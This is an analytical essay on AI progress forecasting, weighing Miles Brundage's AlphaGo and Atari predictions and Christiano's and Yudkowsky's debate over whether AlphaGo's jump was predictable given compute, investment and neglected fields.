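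On 1 March 2016, eight days before the first game of the Lee Sedol match, Brundage put AlphaGo's chance of winning the match at 65%. He was also 90% confident that the score would be 4–1 or 5–0, whichever side won. AlphaGo won 4–1, so both forecasts came true, although Brundage took little credit for the first because many people had expected AlphaGo to win.

The bolder forecast was a 90% chance that the match would end 4–1 or 5–0 for either side. If each side had an even chance in every game, that would happen only 37.5% of the time. The forecast therefore implied a clear mismatch, but not which side would be stronger. Brundage had argued in his post that human players span a fairly small part of the range of possible skill, so a program is more likely to be well below or well above the best of them than level with them.

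Brundage also made a forecast in his post, with explicit assumptions about computing power. He extended the trend across GPUs in DeepMind's hardware study from two seconds per move to the equivalent of five minutes, and got a rating of around 3500, roughly Lee Sedol's level. The increase in time is 150-fold, or 7.2 doublings, so reaching 3500 from the largest version's rating of 3168 required about 46 points per doubling. AlphaGo had gained close to that much per doubling when it moved from one machine to the cluster. The match did not test this projection because DeepMind had also improved the program since October, as Brundage expected it would.

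### The Atari forecasts

Brundage later forecast scores on a different benchmark, a set of 49 to 57 Atari video games. Researchers train one algorithm separately on each game, using the same settings, and convert its scores to a scale on which random play is 0% and a professional game tester is 100%. They usually report the median across games because a few enormous scores can distort the mean.

In spring 2016 Brundage drew a straight line and an exponential curve through past results and predicted a median of 190% to 250% by the end of the year. In January 2017 he reported that two new DeepMind results were near the bottom and top of that range. But a year later he put the best median of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% for an algorithm with settings tuned to each game, so his first success depended on which results counted.

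Brundage predicted with 80% confidence that the median score at the end of 2017 would be between 300% and 500%, and with 60% confidence that it would be between 400% and 500%. He also gave a 60% chance to a mean between 1,500% and 4,000%. All three predictions came true as worded. Ape-X, a system in which many copies of the program play at once and send useful experiences to a central learner, set the median record of 434%, but it used far more computing power and many more frames of play than earlier systems. The best median Brundage knew of from resources comparable to those of 2016 was Rainbow's 223%, well below his predicted range.

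Brundage had asked Marc Bellemare, who worked on Atari-playing programs, to help judge the results. Bellemare thought that all three forecasts were false "compute-for-compute", despite significant progress. In his view, comparing Ape-X with earlier methods mostly measured the resources researchers had. Brundage had raised the same objection to comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone. Bellemare added that making a method work on a large distributed system is also an achievement, which applies to AlphaGo too.

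Brundage then graded his 2017 forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast adds 0.09 to the sum when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brundage scored 0.22, slightly better than chance. His printed calculation includes one forecast he had said he would leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21.

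He concluded that his forecasts from quantitative trends had done well compared with those from expert opinion or a sense of which research areas were popular. The scores bear him out, but only if forecasts may come true through extra computing power:

| 2017 forecasts | Brier score as worded | Brier score on equal computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Three Atari score forecasts | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Eight others | 0.25 | 0.25 |
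| All eleven | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Brundage's trend-based forecasts were otherwise his best, but by Bellemare's standard they did much worse than chance. There were also only three of them, and Ape-X alone settled two. Of all his forecasts, the four that were wrong as worded overestimated progress. He therefore deserves less credit for the Go tweet, since someone who usually expects fast progress will tend to be right when progress is fast.

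The Atari record supports Brundage's view that simple extrapolation can work, but it also shows what such a forecast leaves out. Extending a trend in record scores amounts to betting that the resources behind them will keep growing, even if the forecaster never mentions computing power. One can separate that bet from the rest of the forecast by writing

P(success by time t) = Σ P(r) × P(success by time t, given r),

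where r stands for a level of hardware, data and effort and the sum covers all the possible levels. The experts Champandard described had an opinion about the second factor, since they thought that more effort would bring success sooner. Brundage's tweet of January 2015 was partly about the first, since he expected DeepMind to work on Go. Neither he nor anyone he cites put numbers on both before October 2015.

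One of his 2017 forecasts did set a limit on training data. He gave a 70% chance that some program would match the score of A3C, a 2016 algorithm, using 5% as much. Rainbow achieved this, and both he and Bellemare judged the forecast true. They had trouble settling it because papers rarely reported scores at different stages of training. Bellemare at first assumed that A3C had used about 320 million frames, which would have left Rainbow just short. He changed his verdict after working out from other papers that the figure was closer to a billion.

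## Whether unusual investment explains the jump

Someone who knew in early 2015 how much DeepMind was about to invest in Go would have expected faster progress than someone extrapolating from Zen and Crazy Stone. Brundage therefore asked readers to adjust for data and effort as well as hardware. He had less evidence for the data and effort adjustments, and the data adjustment turned out to be the weaker of the two.

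### Data and effort

AlphaGo's policy network learned from 160,000 games played on KGS. Brundage thought it "possible" that this dataset had helped, but said he had not looked carefully at other programs' data. Other programs did use similar data. According to Silver and colleagues, the strongest already relied on policies trained to predict expert moves. Those policies were shallow, or combined features of the position in a simple weighted sum, whereas AlphaGo used deep networks. Much of what AlphaGo gained from human games therefore came from a better way of learning from them.

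The collection was not huge by human standards either. In a January 2016 thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter estimated that a professional with ten years' experience might know as many as 100,000 games, while another thought the number was more likely in the tens of thousands. AlphaGo differed from a professional in that it trained on each position nearly 200 times.

Brundage wrote that the importance of the human games might stay unclear until DeepMind trained a version entirely through self-play, and that readers should think more highly of the methods if this worked. AlphaGo Zero's success shows that strong play does not require human games. But AlphaGo Zero also used far more computation in training, so the 2015 program might still have needed them.

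Brundage estimated that DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people. The lower number came from a remark by David Silver in a DeepMind video and the upper from the *Nature* paper's author list, so neither measures how long anyone worked. Still, rival teams were far smaller. He thought AlphaGo was closer in scale to Deep Blue, or to IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, than to any earlier Go program.

Brundage also compared the kinds of effort that went into AlphaGo and Deep Blue. Demis Hassabis had argued that AlphaGo was a more general advance, since Deep Blue depended on a great deal of chess expertise. Brundage replied that Silver and his colleague Aja Huang were experts on computer Go, and that their knowledge had guided the choice of networks and the order of the training steps. The tree search also used some hand-designed features. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had simply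 applied DQN, its existing algorithm for learning Atari games, to Go and got the same result.

### Was the budget unusual?

AlphaGo's training budget was large for Go but ordinary for deep learning. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates how much computation went into training well-known AI systems. Its unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is a thousand trillion operations per second kept up for a day. It gives no figure for the version that beat Fan Hui, but one of its methods can supply a rough one:

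training computation = number of GPUs × days × speed of each GPU × share of that speed in use.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 50 GPUs for about 29 days. OpenAI rates the GPUs in large projects of that period at 5 to 10 trillion operations per second and usually assumes that programs run at a third of that speed. That gives 2.4 to 4.8 petaflop/s-days, not counting the self-play games DeepMind generated for the value network.

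| System | Training computation (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|
| DQN (Atari games) | 0.000027 |
| AlexNet (image recognition, 2012) | 0.0056 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech recognition) | 0.3 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 2.4 to 4.8 |
| Xception (image recognition) | 5 |
| Neural Machine Translation | 79 |
| AlphaGo Zero | about 1,700 |

(The AlphaGo Zero figure follows from OpenAI's statement that it used 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet.)

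OpenAI estimates that large projects between 2014 and 2016 used 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days of computation, which puts AlphaGo in the upper part of the normal range. AlphaGo also fits the trend OpenAI found, in which the computation used by the largest projects grew about tenfold a year. Three years of growth at that rate from AlexNet gives 5.6 petaflop/s-days. The estimates are only accurate to within a factor of two or three, so the difference between 5.6 and AlphaGo's figure means little. However, AlphaGo's training was unusually large for a Go program, taking about 26 times as many GPU-days as the training of Facebook's network.

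DeepMind thus spent roughly as much on Go as big laboratories were spending on image recognition. This supports Brundage's argument, because an observer only had to imagine an ordinary deep learning budget applied to a new problem. But companies had chosen to increase those budgets. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports Ryan Carey's point that the computation a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the computation used in the largest projects. At that rate, computation grew about a thousandfold in the three years from AlexNet to AlphaGo, but cheaper hardware accounts for only a two- to sixfold increase, and most of the rest came from higher spending.

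AlphaGo Zero's budget was another matter. It used 350 to 700 times as much training computation as the version that beat Fan Hui.

### Explaining a jump and expecting one

Suppose that in early 2015 an observer gave a 5% chance that a large company would put a serious team on Go that year. Suppose the observer also gave such a team a 60% chance of beating a professional, and everyone else a 1% chance. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) The chance of a win that year was then

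0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 4%.

The observer would raise this to 60% after learning about the team. The investment explains the win well, but for anyone who did not know about it, the win still had only a 1-in-25 chance. DeepMind waited more than three months to announce its victory, so most outsiders learned of the investment and the result together. Brundage wanted regular forecasts for "different effort/data/hardware levels". Those forecasts would have provided the 60% figure but not the 5% figure.

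Brundage's argument has a serious limit. Once investment is counted, AlphaGo may be a smaller advance in methods, but the win is less sudden only for observers who had some reason to expect that investment, as Brundage did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, took nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. In January 2016 he called the win at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, citing DeepMind's paper. But the paper was reporting how far off people had expected such a win to be, and it had not measured a trend. In March, during the Lee Sedol match, Yudkowsky used AlphaGo to illustrate how a more general AI system might arrive (*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, 2016). In his scenario, someone gets an exciting result, the company "dumps in a ton of research effort and computing power,"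 and five months later something much bigger happens.

Yudkowsky's scenario also involves heavy investment, though he was not replying to Brundage. Brundage thinks the investment makes AlphaGo less surprising, while Yudkowsky expects more surprises because a company can invest heavily again whenever it finds an idea worth scaling up. The two views are compatible if Brundage's is about how much the methods had improved and Yudkowsky's is about how much warning outsiders will get.

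They disagree more about ideas. Yudkowsky credited AlphaGo to "One company with a big insight", and pointed out that DeepMind had kept Monte Carlo tree search but used few of the refinements in other Go programs. In a later passage, which Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* reproduces, he wrote that AlphaGo contained only "a very small amount of innovation" relative to earlier AI and still "broke trends". Both statements can be true only if a few new parts can have a large effect. AlphaGo's ratings suggest that they can, since switching on its two networks raised its rating by more than 1,400 points on the same machine, a gain that a forecaster who tracked only chips, games and staff would have missed.

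After AlphaGo Zero appeared, Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build such a program, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's "silo of expertise", or both. Neither advantage lasted long in Go, as the modest hardware used to train KataGo showed.

### Jumps in neglected fields

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI progress to be mostly gradual, said in a September 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky that DeepMind could make so much progress because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". In general, he expects "localized fast progress most often in places where there hasn't yet been much attention", which offers a way to anticipate jumps without knowing any company's plans. As a technology comes to matter more, more people work on it, and large jumps become rarer.

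An outsider in 2015 could have applied this rule. Teams of one or two people were working on Go, a famous problem, while budgets in the rest of AI grew tenfold a year. That made a jump in Go more likely than one in, say, chip manufacturing. But the rule can't be used to predict when a jump will happen, and many neglected problems stay neglected. The result also depends on what counts as the field, because AlphaGo drew on deep learning, which many people were paid to improve, as well as on work on Go programs, which few were paid to do.

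Not everyone thought of Go as neglected. When DeepMind announced the win, Simon Lucas, a game-AI researcher, told the computer-Go mailing list that he was struggling to think of another "reasonably mature and strongly contested" AI challenge in which a new system had improved so much on existing ones. Computer Go had many rival programs and regular tournaments, which is what Lucas seems to have meant, but it did not have much money. If Christiano is right, competition between small teams does not prevent jumps, because a team of twenty can overtake any of them.

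Christiano also estimated how far AlphaGo was from the trend. He put progress from 1980 to 2015 at about one stone (roughly 230 Elo points) a year. By his estimate, the version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, four years earlier, and one of those stones came from more hardware. That puts it almost exactly on the trend, which is close to what Brundage had suspected.

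The answer depends on the starting point, though, because AlphaGo was near the long-run trend but far above the programs people could play against. Go programs improved little between 2012 and 2015, while Christiano's trend line keeps rising through those years. The program that beat Fan Hui was 1,211 points above the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. At the 200 points a year that Christiano uses elsewhere in the discussion, this is about six years of progress, which outsiders saw arrive all at once.

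Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about six years ahead of schedule. He then noted that DeepMind rated it about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, which is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead. After allowing at least two years for playing hardware, and something for rating inflation from self-play, he settled on "probably 10 years ahead". Although he is inclined to see smooth progress, he still found a large departure from the trend after correcting for hardware. However, he corrected only for the hardware used in play, and AlphaGo Zero's training budget was far more unusual.

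Yudkowsky objected that someone could "fiddle their hindsight" until they found a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. He also thought that going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano answered that his measure, stones, was equivalent to Elo, which Yudkowsky accepted, and that the graph he used dated from before AlphaGo. Christiano could still have chosen that graph with hindsight, though, because other measures available at the time gave dates from 2013 to never. Neither man mentioned Brundage in this exchange, but Yudkowsky's objection applies equally to Brundage's use of the one forecast that came out nearly right.

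### How wide is the human range?

Brundage suggested that people occupy only "a fairly small band" of possible skill. He based this on the range of levels AlphaGo reached with different hardware. He thought that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, with the same algorithms and better machines, Go programs might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. If the project had started 10 or 20 years earlier, it would probably not have reached superhuman play.

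The history of computer Go seems to contradict Brundage. AI Impacts finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and became superhuman in 2017, so they took at least 30 years to cross the human range. It chose 2017 because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie that May and AlphaGo Zero then won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. Even if Ke Jie was the stronger player in May and would have lost only 11% of his games against that version, AlphaGo Zero would have been about his equal.

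Thirty years is how long mostly small teams, on steadily improving computers, took to get from beginner to champion, whereas Brundage was asking how much of that range one large project could cover at once. The top of the range is also much narrower than the whole. Fan Hui was rated 2908 and Brundage put Lee Sedol at around 3500, a gap of about three years' progress at Christiano's rate, which DeepMind covered in five months.

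The scaling results allow a rough test of the single leap. Hernandez and Brown estimate that hardware efficiency grew 11-fold in seven years under Moore's law, doubling about every two years. AlphaGo gained 45 to 55 points per doubling when it moved to the cluster. If that rate held, the same project ten years later would have reached about 3400, just short of Lee Sedol, and twenty years later about 3600 to 3700, somewhat above him. The result supports Brundage, but only if every other Go program had stayed at amateur level. Had they kept improving by 200 points a year, Crazy Stone and Zen would have passed Lee Sedol within about eight years, so a large jump requires both good hardware and other programs that have not yet benefited from it.

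Yudkowsky independently made a similar claim, calling human-level skill "a small and undistinguished region". He joked that AIs had been about as good as the best Go players for "a week in late January". After Lee Sedol won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note admitting that AlphaGo's loss had surprised him and that programs may stay partly superhuman but still beatable for longer than he had thought.

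### Measuring an adjusted trend

Brundage's adjusted trend requires separate measurements of hardware, data, effort and algorithms. OpenAI considers computation unusually easy to quantify, but data and new ideas difficult to track. Effort is even harder to measure, as shown by the use of an author count to estimate the size of DeepMind's team.

Hernandez and Brown isolated part of the progress in algorithms by fixing a level of performance and measuring how much less training computation later methods needed to reach it. The computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell 44-fold by 2019. Better algorithms therefore halved the computation required every 16 months, a faster rate than hardware efficiency improved under Moore's law.

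How much a change in algorithms speeds up training in Go depends on the playing strength at which one compares the programs. When Wu announced new training methods for Go programs, he estimated very roughly that they reached strong professional play up to five times faster than Leela Zero, an open program modeled on AlphaGo Zero. For some earlier stages of training, the improvement was almost a factor of 100.

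A more basic difficulty with AlphaGo is that the method compares later systems with the first one to reach a given level, and no earlier program had reached Fan Hui's. One can measure how much the resources needed to reach that level fell after October 2015, but there is no earlier figure to compare with AlphaGo's. Choosing a level that Crazy Stone had already reached would solve this, but would leave out the part of AlphaGo's strength that surprised people.

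DeepMind's records might show whether unusual investment explains the jump. Issawiki lists three relevant questions: whether there was a jump inside the company, how many designs the team tried, and how good the second-best one was. If the program improved steadily from one design to the next, the jump came largely from outsiders seeing only the last step. If one design did far better than the rest with the same staff and machines, investment cannot explain the improvement. The *Nature* paper does not settle this, because the weaker versions it rates are the finished program with parts switched off or hardware removed, not the designs DeepMind tried along the way.
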